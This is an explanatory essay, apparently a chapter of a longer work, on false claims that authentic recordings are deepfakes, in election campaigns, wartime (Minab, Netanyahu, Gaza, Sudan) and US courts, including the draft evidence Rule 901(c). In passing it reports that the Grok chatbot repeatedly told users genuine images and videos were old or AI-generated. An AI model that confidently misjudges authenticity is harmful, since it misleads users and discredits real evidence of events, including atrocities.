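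PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, asked V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, to examine the audio. He noticed heavy background noise, which forgers have used before to confuse software that detects AI-generated or altered recordings. After isolating the voice, he ran it through 20 detection algorithms. All 20 rated it likely fake, seven with higher probability and 13 with lower. He concluded that the clip was likely fabricated and possibly AI-generated. The agreement supports Vance's claim, but algorithms trained on similar recordings can share a weakness, so it is weaker evidence than agreement among 20 independent tests.

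In June 2025, days before Oklahoma's Democrats met to choose their state leaders, audio circulated in which a voice resembling state representative John Waldron's made racially charged remarks about Black leaders in Tulsa. The Black Wall Street Times (2025), a Tulsa news outlet, ran the audio through several tools and said the tools had confirmed it was fake. One was Resemble.ai, which claims to be more than 90% accurate.

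"Confirmed" is too strong a word for the result of a single detection tool. Suppose the tool catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and that 20% of leaked political clips are forged. Of 100 leaked clips, it will flag 18 forgeries and 8 genuine recordings, so a flagged clip has a 69% chance of being fake. Using more tools raises that figure only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

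The public may also disbelieve a true denial. In January 2024, people shared a recording that they said was of a Baltimore County school principal insulting Jewish people and Black students. His union called it AI-generated, but the Press Herald reported that most commenters on social media seemed to think it was real. Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics specialist, found an unnaturally even cadence and signs of splicing, but said he could not be certain without knowing where the clip came from. Police later charged the school's athletic director, whom the principal had been investigating, with making the recording. A political candidate in the principal's position would have had only days to clear their name.

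A politician's denial is easier to check when it does not depend on whether the recording is real. In October 2026, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, returned to his campaign after nine days out of public view, which his office attributed to flu. An activist then posted a 47-second phone call in which a woman at an Ohio mental health clinic seemed to confirm that Talarico had just left its care. Talarico replied that he had never been to Ohio. The clinic said he had "never received treatment" there, according to Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026). The clinic's statement contradicts the story whether the woman on the call was mistaken, an impostor or a synthetic voice.

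### Disputes that nobody has settled

The most damaging audio of the midterm campaign was still unexplained weeks after it became national news. It is a 25-second clip of a man identified as Jeremy Moss, a Jewish state senator in Michigan who was running for Congress. The speaker says that the whole purpose of his campaign is to make sure America continues to support Israel, and that America "is not our homeland".

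Someone posted the clip on Reddit in November 2025, but few people noticed. Aisha Farooqi, one of Moss's opponents in the Democratic primary, shared it on 21 July 2026. Moss beat her on 4 August by more than 26,000 votes. Three days later, an advocacy group posted a version that drew more than 1.5 million views and whose captions falsely claimed that the speaker calls America a "pawn" of Israel. Moss did not publicly call the audio "manipulated and unsourced" until after the primary, according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a 'Fabrication'* (2026).

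On 20 August, the left-wing streamer Hasan Piker displayed the quotation and suggested that such statements could provoke violence against American Jews. Politicians in both parties condemned him. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic Senate candidate in Michigan, who had campaigned with Piker, distanced himself. Moss then told the Detroit News that the clip was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication".

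Farooqi wrote that a "simple audio analysis" would prove the voice was his. The Washington Post asked specialists to analyse the clip, and *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* (Goodwin, 2026) describes what they found. Farid found no sign of AI using a model that his company had trained to distinguish real voices from AI-generated ones. He heard no splices, and the file's metadata suggested an iPhone recording. Henk van Ess, an investigator who specialises in detecting AI-generated material, reported that a commercial detector had not flagged the clip either. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs said that its software had not made it.

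These findings are evidence against a complete fabrication by AI, but the speaker could be a mimic, or someone could have cut a longer recording to remove its context. Neither analyst compared the voice with known samples of Moss's speech. The clip's first appearance is also in dispute, because TrackAIPAC, the group whose name appears on the Reddit forum, told the Post that the forum was an impostor. Farooqi would not say who made the recording.

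Moss's own statements are also ambiguous, because a "manipulated" clip could have false captions, a misleading cut or a cloned voice. His spokeswoman did not answer when the Post asked whether he denied saying particular sentences. His Republican opponent, Ethan Baker, suggested that Moss might have meant the captions. This doesn't show that Moss is lying, because a person whose voice was forged may also answer vaguely, out of anger or on a lawyer's advice.

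On 4 December 2026, Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass denounced an audio clip of a voice resembling hers. Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026) quotes her as calling the language in it "deeply offensive" and urging people to check sources before sharing. Her statement was firm and specific but offered no evidence about how the clip was made, so anyone judging it the next day had to rely on her word and on how likely they thought such a forgery was.

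It is harder for specialists to show that a recording is genuine than to look for signs of forgery. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a case that reached WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a network of forensic experts who help journalists and human rights workers. It involved an alleged WhatsApp conversation in which Bolivia's former president, Evo Morales, planned to disrupt the 2025 elections. The experts received a recording of the audio playing on another device, which blurs the traces that detectors look for. A linguist and native Spanish speaker recognised speech rhythms and grammar that helped to confirm that the recording was authentic.

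In another Bolivian case, experts cloned the voice of the businessman Marcelo Claure and compared the result with the suspect clip. This method requires skill and plenty of genuine speech, so it works best for famous people. Experts have fewer recordings of a town council candidate to work with, but a forger now needs only a few seconds of speech.

### Doubt raised by people who are not in the recording

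In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo claimed that the New Year video address he released after his stroke was a deepfake. He looked stiff in it and slurred his words slightly. On 7 January 2019, soldiers seized the state radio station and announced that they were taking power, but loyal forces defeated them within hours. Forensic tests found no evidence that the video was forged.

The leader of the soldiers who attempted a coup against Bongo announced that the president's address had reinforced doubts about whether he was able to govern. That reason assumes that the sick man on the screen really was the president, although people often say that a deepfake claim caused the coup attempt. The rumour of a forgery probably added to the suspicion around Bongo, as Rini argues, but a video of a visibly ill leader might have prompted the same attempt even if everyone had trusted it.

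Governments also dismiss many pictures at once. In October 2017, Spanish police used force to stop an independence referendum in Catalonia, and images of injured voters spread around the world. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, told a British broadcaster that some of the pictures were fake. Fact-checkers did find old photographs from other events among them, but news crews had filmed officers striking people at polling stations, and Human Rights Watch later documented excessive force. By pointing to the false pictures, Dastis cast doubt on the genuine ones without disputing any of them.

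After protests over the cost of living led to rioting and looting in French cities, Trump blamed Muslim migrants without evidence. On 21 October 2026, Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of repeating manipulated information and said, "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France." He did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false, according to ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report.

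A week later, a fact-check for a Mediterranean media observatory gave his charge some support. Theodosiou (2026), *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, found that detection tools identified one widely shared picture as synthetic. It purportedly showed an elderly couple whom robbers had stripped to their underwear. Macron therefore seems to have been right that there were fakes. But the riots were real, and he had given no way to tell which pictures were not, so his remark didn't help someone looking at a particular video of a burning shop. If he had named the picture of the couple, others could have checked it and left the rest alone.

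Ordinary viewers also dismiss genuine recordings as fake without a politician prompting them. The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, quotes examples from Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a data integrity centre run by two Californian universities. They include videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers, filmed days before officers killed him in Minneapolis in January 2026. Viewers who dismiss such a video may gain nothing personally. They may be mistaken, or they may not want it to be true, a reaction that Chesney and Citron described before they named the liar's dividend.

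### How common are these claims?

Nobody has a reliable count of how often politicians claim that a recording is fake. The closest figure comes from WITNESS, which reported in a May 2026 submission that about a third of the cases people sent to its Rapid Response Force were authentic media that someone had falsely called AI-generated. WITNESS drew on more than three years of cases from countries including Ghana, India, Georgia, Bolivia and the United States.

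This share describes the cases that reached a small group of experts. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights workers choose what to send, and they have no reason to submit an undisputed holiday video or a forgery that anyone can spot. The share therefore depends on what people submit as well as on what is happening in the world:

share = aD / (aD + bF)

D is the number of authentic clips that someone has called AI-generated, and a is the proportion of them that people submit. F is the number of AI-generated or altered clips, and b is the proportion of those that people submit. The formula leaves out inconclusive cases. Two invented worlds give the same answer:

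| | D | a | F | b | Cases submitted | Authentic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims are rare | 100 | 50% | 10,000 | 1% | 50 authentic, 100 fake | 33% |
| False claims are common | 10,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 2% | 100 authentic, 200 fake | 33% |

The second world has a hundred times as many false claims, but the experts would see the same third. The figure also isn't the chance that any given video is genuine, since almost no authentic footage is ever disputed.

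The WITNESS figure does not measure lying by politicians either. WITNESS counts claims by "political actors or confused audiences" together and does not publish the split. If politicians made one in five of these false claims, their claims would make up only about 7% of the cases, and some of those politicians may have been honestly mistaken. One of WITNESS's examples is a wartime rumour about a video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a coffee shop, which spread among people online.

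Selection can also hide false denials. Nobody needed a forensic network to check Trump's remark about the window, because his own staff had already explained the video. Journalists could settle Fine's case with a photograph of his cap. The network is more likely to receive poor audio in languages that detection software handles badly, and WITNESS argues that politicians can most easily discredit real recordings under these conditions.

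Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content is rising even faster than AI manipulation. They see many cases and are in a good position to notice a change, but they give no yearly counts, and any increase in their caseload could also come from more journalists learning that the network exists. The figure does show that false claims of fakery are a substantial part of the work of people who investigate deepfakes, and a detector that only searches for signs of AI leaves much of that work undone.

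### What have the deniers gained?

It is hard to find a case in which someone measured a benefit to a politician from calling a recording fake. A researcher would need to know how voters regarded the politician before the recording, after it and after the denial, and how they would have regarded the politician without the denial. Experiments can estimate the last of these by assigning some people to hear no reply. An election has no such comparison group, and none of these disputes came with polling that would help make up for its absence.

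Election results are only a rough test of whether a denial worked, and in most of these cases the timing makes even that test impossible. Fine and Moss won their primaries before they disputed the recordings. Fouts won an election after denying that his tapes were genuine, but he could have won for many other reasons. Thiaga Rajan lost the finance ministry, though he might have lost it sooner if he had admitted the clips were genuine. Trump made his remark when no vote was near.

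Politicians may benefit from calling a recording fake in ways that votes would not show. Fine's answer let him end an awkward interview without admitting anything. A denial can also give party colleagues a reason to stay silent and change the subject from what the politician said to whether the clip is real. These gains are plausible, and Greg Bowen, a Democratic consultant in Michigan, told the Post that it had become easy for people to dismiss controversies as fake, though this is his impression and not a measurement. A denial can also prolong a story. Fine's comments to TMZ brought the mailbox back into the news two weeks after his primary, and Trump's led to a joke about a maintenance job on late-night television.

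These claims also harm people who have no part in the dispute. Claire Wardle, a misinformation specialist at Cornell University, told the Post that cases like Moss's could leave people feeling too uncertain to take part in politics. Sarah Kreps, who studies technology and politics, also at Cornell, says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that constant vigilance is tiring, and that people may save effort by assuming content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Real forgeries make this assumption easier to justify. In the same midterm campaign, Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, promoted an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent calling voters "peasants".

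## How has doubt about footage been used in war?

A reporter could check the video of Randy Fine against campaign footage and a police report. In a war there may be no police report, no witness within reach and no working internet connection, while forged pictures of the same event are already spreading. This makes it easier to deny a genuine recording and harder to answer the denial. Some people who call wartime footage fake are lying, but many seem to be mistaken. Someone with good reason to distrust a government can still be wrong about a picture it has published.

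### Why denial is easier in war

Governments can keep most footage from getting out. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), the Ethiopian state imposed communications blackouts during the 2020 to 2022 war in the Tigray region, probably to hide atrocities. In Iran, during a violent crackdown on protests in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. Photographs of pooled blood in Shiraz reached WITNESS, where Alimardani works, but they showed only the ground, because anyone raising the phone higher risked being seen. A stranger has almost no way to work out where or when such photographs were taken.

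Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *When seeing is no longer believing* that Alison Killing, who works on visual investigations at the Financial Times, said far less footage had come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine. In April 2026 the satellite company Planet Labs also stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East. Investigators therefore have less to compare a disputed clip with.

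Many people near the fighting have learned not to believe official statements. When Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, some Iranians assumed their government was exaggerating the death toll until they saw the damage themselves. They also distrusted Israeli evacuation warnings, and forged emergency alerts were circulating alongside the real ones. Given both governments' records, these doubts were reasonable, but acting on them could have been fatal.

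Wars also produce many actual forgeries, some from official sources. Early in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Netanyahu's account posted a video in which he seemed to address Iranians in Farsi, a language he does not speak. The footage was real, but the voice was AI-generated. Iran's embassy in Austria published an AI-generated picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Spanish fact-checkers exposed both, according to EBU Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines*, a round-up by European public broadcasters. DW journalists Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge in *Fact check* that the German broadcaster was among the outlets that mistakenly used AI-generated pictures of Iran.

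A Brookings analysis counted more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI-generated content that users had attached to posts on X since the start of the war, the highest level since generative AI became widely available. These notes were still a small share of the disputed material on X. They record users' suspicions rather than confirmed forgeries, and some were wrong.

### The graves at Minab

On the first day of that war, an attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said it killed 168 people, most of them children. Alimardani and Rigot attribute the attack to the United States. In the first days, the United States said only that it was investigating. The school stands next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images showed damage to both. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, could not confirm the number of dead, and an internet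 blackout made checking harder, according to the BBC report reposted by the Lemkin Institute as *Iran school and nearby military base struck multiple times, satellite image reveals*.

Days later Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted an aerial photograph of rows of small graves that he said were for more than 160 girls. Accounts belonging to Iranian opponents of the government abroad called the photograph AI-generated. They based this on its appearance, according to Alimardani, quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* (2026). People said of the pictures from Minab that "the lighting is too good" or that the scene looked like a performance.

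In India, the lawyer and political influencer Shashank Shekhar Jha instead told a spokeswoman for the opposition Congress party, who had shared the photograph, that it showed Indonesia during the Covid pandemic. This contradicted the claim that the photograph was computer-generated. Jha's post gave no source, and more than 600,000 people had viewed it by the time the fact-checking site Alt News (2026) examined it.

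Alt News searched for earlier copies of the photograph and traced it to Araghchi's post and to Reuters, which had published it on 2 March with a credit to Iran's foreign media department. The Iranian embassy in India had posted four more pictures of the burial site. Alt News compared one of them with Google Maps and identified the place as Minab's cemetery. BBC Verify separately reported that aerial footage showed at least 100 marked or freshly dug graves.

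These checks establish that the photograph was genuine and showed Minab, but other evidence is needed to determine how many people died and who fired. For example, BBC Verify had a handwritten list of 56 names from Iranian media and found at least three of them on coffins in a video.

None of this reporting shows what the accusers knew. Jha repeated his claim the next day about another picture of the cemetery, which suggests that he had not checked, but he may have been careless rather than lying. Honest viewers also had reasons to be confused. The British fact-checkers Full Fact reported that an AI-generated picture of the funeral was spreading at the same time, and that the account that posted the earliest copy they found had said it was AI-generated. Some people doubted that children would have been in class on a Saturday, which is a normal school day in Iran. When users asked Grok, the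 chatbot on X, about a genuine picture of the destruction, it answered for hours that the picture was old. DW found that other people had attributed a real video of the ruined school to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan.

Journalists in several countries had to answer these claims, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that the bereaved carried the heaviest burden because they had to prove that their grief was real. Most of the people who called the photograph fake were opponents of Iran's government, which has itself long dismissed evidence of its violence as a foreign fabrication. Its enemies sometimes make this easier. In April 2026 Eyal Yakoby, a pro-Israel commentator, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran as if it showed the January killings of protesters. Fact-checkers exposed the fake, and Alimardani and Rigot argue that it then helped Iran's government cast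 doubt on all evidence of the killings, though they don't name an official who used it that way.

### Netanyahu's attempts to prove that he was alive

Rumours about Benjamin Netanyahu's whereabouts began before anyone called his videos deepfakes. On the first evening of the war, Israel's official plane landed in Berlin, and a TikTok video claiming he had fled drew more than two million views. Klingberg (2026) reports in *Fact check* that only the crew was on board, and Netanyahu was photographed in Israel that week. By the second week, people were saying he was dead and citing his absence from a military meeting on 11 March as confirmation, according to Tuquero (2026) in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*.

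Netanyahu gave a press briefing by video on 12 March. In a blurred still that circulated afterwards, one hand seemed to have six fingers, a mistake that image generators used to make often. Users concluded that the video was AI-generated and that Netanyahu must therefore be dead. Fact-checkers looked at the whole briefing and found five fingers on each hand. The apparent sixth finger was the bulge of his palm below the little finger. Grok nevertheless told users that the hand had six fingers and that this was a classic sign of AI (Chowdhury 2026, *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*).

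Netanyahu then made a series of videos to prove that he was alive:

| Date | What he posted | What doubters said |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | He orders coffee in a Jerusalem café, jokes about the rumours and shows both hands | The coffee should have spilled, and a screen on the counter showed the year 2024 |
| 16 March | He talks to people outdoors and poses for pictures | A ring vanished from his finger |
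| 17 March | He tells the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, "Yes, I'm alive" | — |

Grok also called the café video a deepfake. In a note attached to the outdoor video, X users cited the ring and called the footage fake.

The café video became one of the most thoroughly examined clips of the war. The café published its own photographs of the visit, and Tuquero matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the interior from September 2025. Hany Farid's company found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. V.S. Subrahmanian and a colleague got mixed results when they analyzed the videos but established that the screen on the counter showed a date in 2026. Chowdhury sent the clip to WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which passed it to three independent teams, none of which found significant evidence of manipulation. Some of their tools had flagged the pixels around the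 cup, which the experts attributed to the strong contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket.

New videos were a weak answer to people who believed his office was forging them. These people would expect a new video whether he was alive or dead, so on Fallis's account each one gave them little or no information. The café's photographs were better evidence because they came from somebody else. Accounts from a crowd of strangers who had met him would have been better still.

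The documented deceptions in this case came from people who wanted to show that Netanyahu was dead. Someone made an AI-generated video of an injured man resembling him on a heap of rubble, and an account called "The Kremlin" posted what looked like a message from his office saying that staff were trying to contact him. There is no evidence that the office posted it. Most of the people who studied Netanyahu's fingers and coffee cup probably believed what they said, but mistook the effects of video compression for signs of AI. Tal Hagin, who investigates images from conflicts, told Chowdhury that people start from a conclusion and look for evidence that fits it. When someone disproves one clue, they move on to the next.

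Netanyahu's office gained nothing obvious from the doubt, so this was not a liar's dividend. It is also unclear how many people believed he was dead. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, but that count includes jokes and denials.

### Saeed Ismail's blanket

Saeed Ismail was 22 when the war in Gaza drove him from his home in the north, and he went online to raise money to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being AI-generated because the English words on his blanket were garbled. Image generators often garble text, but so do manufacturers who use English as decoration on cheap textiles. Alimardani and Rigot, who tell his story, say he spent hours arguing that he was real.

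Ismail's accusers may have been sincere, since people have good reason to look for signs of fraud when a stranger asks them for money. But a donor's false alarm may deprive the person in the picture of money for a meal, and the donor loses nothing by it. Ismail could not easily settle the matter with a video, since anyone who thought his photographs were AI-generated could say the video was too.

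Another Gaza case was almost certainly deliberate. In April 2024 someone used AI to add a third leg to a genuine photograph of an injured man at Al Shifa Hospital, and people shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Hagin traced the original, but the altered copy continued to circulate.

In May 2025 a video spread of people in Gaza cheering as they queued for food at a site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, which the United States and Israel backed. Critics of the foundation said the video was AI-generated, but Farid found no sign of that. Alimardani and Rigot regard it as propaganda that used real footage to give a false impression of how Palestinians saw the foundation. The critics had reason to distrust the publisher, but they wrongly took that as evidence that the footage was fake.

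### Actual and perceived deepfakes in Sudan

Sudan's war began in April 2023 between the army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) argues that AI forgeries were still rare there and that much of the damage came from people calling things forgeries. The paper distinguishes actual deepfakes, which lead people to believe something false, from "perceived" deepfakes, which are authentic material that people reject because they think it is AI-generated.

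To see how people reacted to each, Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under several posts on X, aiming for 80 to 100 per post. Mohamed went through the comments three times, labelled each as trusting, distrusting, irrelevant or indifferent, and sorted the reasons people gave for distrust. Several posts were unsuitable, and the published results cover two.

One post contained an actual deepfake. In March 2024 Jonny Gould, an Israeli news presenter, shared audio in which a voice like al-Burhan's discussed attacks on civilians. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, found that it was AI-generated. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust, but only about 10% of the reasons for distrust concerned forgery. The largest group, 37%, concerned Gould and his motives. In another 16%, commenters accepted the recording but disputed what Gould said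 about it. These commenters might well have believed a forgery from someone on their own side.

The other post was a false deepfake claim made to protect a politician. In the summer of 2023 someone leaked a recording of Mubarak Ardol and two other men making embarrassing remarks about the 2018 revolution and leading politicians. Ardol replied that opponents had made it with AI, but an investigation that Mohamed cites found it authentic. Of 105 comments, 91% expressed distrust of Ardol's statement and only two supported him. The most common reason for distrust, at 35%, was that AI could not have produced the overlapping voices, the navigation device speaking in the background, or the local slang and private jokes, though that argument would be weaker now.

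Ardol's statement added that it was now easy to imitate anyone's voice, "even those who are deceased". Mohamed reads this as a reference to Hemedti. Early in the war, supporters of the army had claimed that he was dead and that any new footage of him was AI-generated, although detection software did not support the claim about the footage. Some said that a twin or a humanoid robot had replaced him. Beam Reports later surveyed people about the rumour. Among 378 who had seen a video of him afterwards, 53% thought it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

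Army supporters ran the campaign, but Mohamed argues that it spread because many people wanted it to be true. Some thought Hemedti deserved to die, and others hoped his death would end the war. People who passed the story on may have believed it, so it can be hard to tell deliberate denial from honest mistake, even within one rumour. Hemedti did not start this denial and had no way to end it, whereas Ardol made his own denial and had the most to gain from it, as commenters pointed out.

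The two results are not directly comparable, because one comes from comments and the other from a survey. The comments are weak evidence of what Sudanese people in general believed. Nobody asked the commenters whether they thought the recordings were genuine, so Mohamed had to infer it. People who comment are probably more political than those who only watch, the most-liked comments favour the majority view, and X's algorithm influences who sees a post. Two posts are too few to show how well false denials usually work in a war.

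### Who does the checking

Netanyahu could publish one video after another, and journalists had at least five groups of specialists examine the footage, while Ismail had to answer his accusers himself. In Tigray, a human rights defender whom Alimardani and Rigot call Almaz said people edited pictures and videos to discredit her while the blackouts kept other evidence from getting out.

Even investigators who have the means to check footage now take longer to do it. Sam Dubberley of Human Rights Watch told the Reuters Institute that forgeries had not changed how his team examines possible war crimes, but that establishing what happened takes more time. Manisha Ganguly, who leads visual forensics at the Guardian, said the work once needed little more than a laptop, a phone and perhaps a camera, and may now need expensive software. WITNESS has received more requests for forensic checks than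 ever before, and human rights groups have begun asking it to test genuine footage before anyone has disputed it. People who preserve footage for a possible trial must now establish that nobody generated or altered it with AI, as well as where and when it was filmed.

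## What happens when someone in court says a recording is forged?

A commander who calls footage of his crimes fake may later have to make that claim in court, where rules determine who must prove what. American courts require fairly little evidence that a recording is genuine before letting a jury see it, and the jury then decides whether to believe it. Judges have mostly rejected deepfake claims made without evidence, but answering those claims still took time and money. Forged recordings have also reached courts, so a rule that stops people from falsely calling recordings fake can also stop victims of forgery from challenging forged ones.

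### How a recording reaches the jury

Suppose the hospital's nurses sue the city, and their best evidence is a dinner guest's recording of the mayor agreeing to the sale. Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), which most states have copied in some form, requires the nurses to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that the recording is what they say it is. The judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine, so a judge who suspects a forgery may still have to admit the recording.

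The guest can meet this test by testifying that he made the recording at the dinner. If he doesn't testify, somebody who knows the mayor's voice can identify it. Voice cloning weakens the second method, because a good clone sounds right to people who know the speaker.

Once the judge admits the recording, the city can cross-examine the guest, call an expert, or have the mayor deny under oath that she said it. The jury may disbelieve the recording entirely and doesn't have to reach a separate verdict on it. In a civil case like this one, the nurses must show that their whole claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whether or not the jury believes any one exhibit.

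### Claims with nothing behind them

Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in 2018 when his Tesla hit a highway barrier in California with its Autopilot software on. His family sued Tesla and wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements, including a remark at a 2016 conference that Teslas could already drive more safely than a person. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the statements were his. They argued that Musk, like many public figures, was the subject of many deepfakes, but offered no evidence that anyone had forged these recordings.

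In April 2023 the judge, Evette Pennypacker, wrote that Tesla's reasoning would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then hide behind the possibility of a deepfake. Her tentative ruling ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours about whether he had made the statements. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, just before the trial. The suggestion of forgery probably left Tesla worse off, since it gave the judge a reason to put Musk under oath, where a false denial is a crime. Even so, the family had to go to a judge to establish that Musk had said something in front of an audience.

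Lawyers for at least two people charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, also suggested that video evidence might be fake or altered. Courts convicted both men. Prosecutors in Reffitt's case did not rely on a single clip, and his own son testified against him. In Canada, the judge in *R. v. Medow* (2025) acknowledged that deepfakes are real and getting better, but would not believe, without evidence, that anyone had tampered with the video from officers' body cameras. In *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (2026), the lawyer Kyla Lee describes the ruling and the council's guidance, which cites it. The council tells judges not to accept such a claim just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss it without considering it.

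A lawyer can also avoid calling any particular recording fake and tell the jury that nothing on a screen can be trusted. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, thinks judges can already stop this. It cites two rulings:

- In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeal court agreed that a judge was right to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to fake a text message. The defence had made no effort to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case.
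- In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel told a New York jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defence won, and the court then set the judgment aside.

The second case shows how much harm a baseless claim can do even when it fails. Nobody can know how much the remark swayed the jury, but it wasted a whole trial. A plaintiff with less money or patience might have given up. Many false claims will also never lead to a ruling, because the other side drops the recording or settles for less.

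### When the forgery is the exhibit

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, Ariel and Maridol Mendones sued without a lawyer and submitted a video of what appeared to be a witness supporting their case. The witness spoke in a monotone, her face was fuzzy, and every few seconds she twitched and repeated the same expressions. Judge Victoria Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and threw out the case in September 2025.

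She caught it by looking, but it was crude by the standards of 2025, so her success is weak evidence that looking will expose the next forgery. In a federal case in Texas, a better fake led to an indictment. An informant had given prosecutors fabricated audiovisual material about an event that never happened. They later dropped the case, and the reason became public only when a court sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established whether the informant used AI. The public record contains no ruling on whether the material was authentic and no sign that a forensic examination exposed it.

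The people who write the rules learned of the Texas case from a judge's response to a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The Center published the results in March 2026. Of the 931 judges who took part, 15 had faced a dispute over a possible deepfake, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI* (2026). Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* says that in most federal courtrooms an objection consisting only of the word "deepfake" would fail.

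These figures are good evidence that deepfake disputes were rare in federal courts up to early 2026, but they don't count forgeries that nobody noticed. They also leave out state courts, which hear most American cases, including nearly all disputes over housing and divorce. The parties in such cases, which include *Mendones*, often have no lawyer and no money for an expert.

### The draft rule on deepfake claims

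The committee considered a rule on fabricated electronic evidence in November 2024, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. It decided to wait, and in May 2026 it decided to wait again, citing the survey and the small number of known cases. Because changing the federal rules takes years, it has written a draft that it could bring forward quickly if the problem grows.

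Under draft Rule 901(c), someone who says that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they do, the other side must convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic, or the jury won't see it. Parties must normally give notice of a deepfake claim before the trial.

The second step would change the present rule. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the recording of the mayor is genuine. Under the present rule, the nurses can play it to the jury if a reasonable juror could believe the dinner guest. Under the draft, once the city has produced some evidence of fabrication, the judge must exclude the recording, because 40% is less than an even chance. The guest's testimony would not normally be enough to raise that figure because, the committee reasons, a witness may sincerely vouch for a deepfake.

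The draft rule covers only generative AI. If the city said that an ordinary editing program had cut the word "never" from the recording, the old rule would apply, even though such an edit would mislead the jury just as badly. The committee has asked for advice on widening the draft rule to all AI, but that change would still leave out most cheapfakes.

### Should a deepfake claim need evidence?

The committee's main reason for requiring evidence is that a bare claim of forgery is easy to make but expensive to answer. It does not think a party should have to show from the start that every video or audio file it offers is not a deepfake.

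The objection to the draft concerns people whose face or voice has been forged but who cannot show it, often because they have no expert and the other side holds the original file. The draft gives them no right to inspect the original before the judge asks for evidence, although the ordinary rules on exchanging documents may help.

The committee has not settled whether a sworn denial would count as evidence of fabrication, and much depends on the answer. Under the present rule, a witness can get a recording admitted by swearing that it is genuine. By the same logic, a mayor who swears that she never said the words and was never at the dinner has given a reasonable person grounds to think the recording is fake. If judges accept that, a victim with no money can still have a challenge considered, but so can a liar willing to risk a perjury charge, and the nurses must then meet the higher standard.

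An easy first step followed by a demanding second one could keep out authentic recordings that only the person who made them can vouch for, such as a bystander's video of a police officer. This is the most serious objection to the draft as an answer to the liar's dividend. If judges refuse to accept a sworn denial as enough for the first step, the bystander is safer, but the victim of a cloned voice is worse off.

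Others think the committee has been too slow. In late 2024, Maura Grossman, who works on law and computer science, said that judges need tools to keep jurors from seeing material that credible evidence suggests is a deepfake, because deepfakes can affect memory and perception. The law professor Rebecca Delfino warned that waiting would leave judges without those tools for at least three to five years, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. Grossman also wanted credible evidence first, so her dispute with the committee was mostly about timing. Neither objection concerned unsupported claims that a recording is fake.

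### Judge or jury?

Delfino (2025) asked the committee to go further and have the judge, rather than the jury, decide whether a recording is authentic. This would protect jurors from a vivid forgery that they might remember even after hearing it was fake, but it assumes that judges would decide better than jurors.

Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier of Florida State University tested that assumption on 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students. Each person sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), participants did slightly worse than chance overall. They did no better than chance on images and audio, and worse than chance on video and text. Legal training made no difference, and participants were most confident about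 the kind of material they judged worst.

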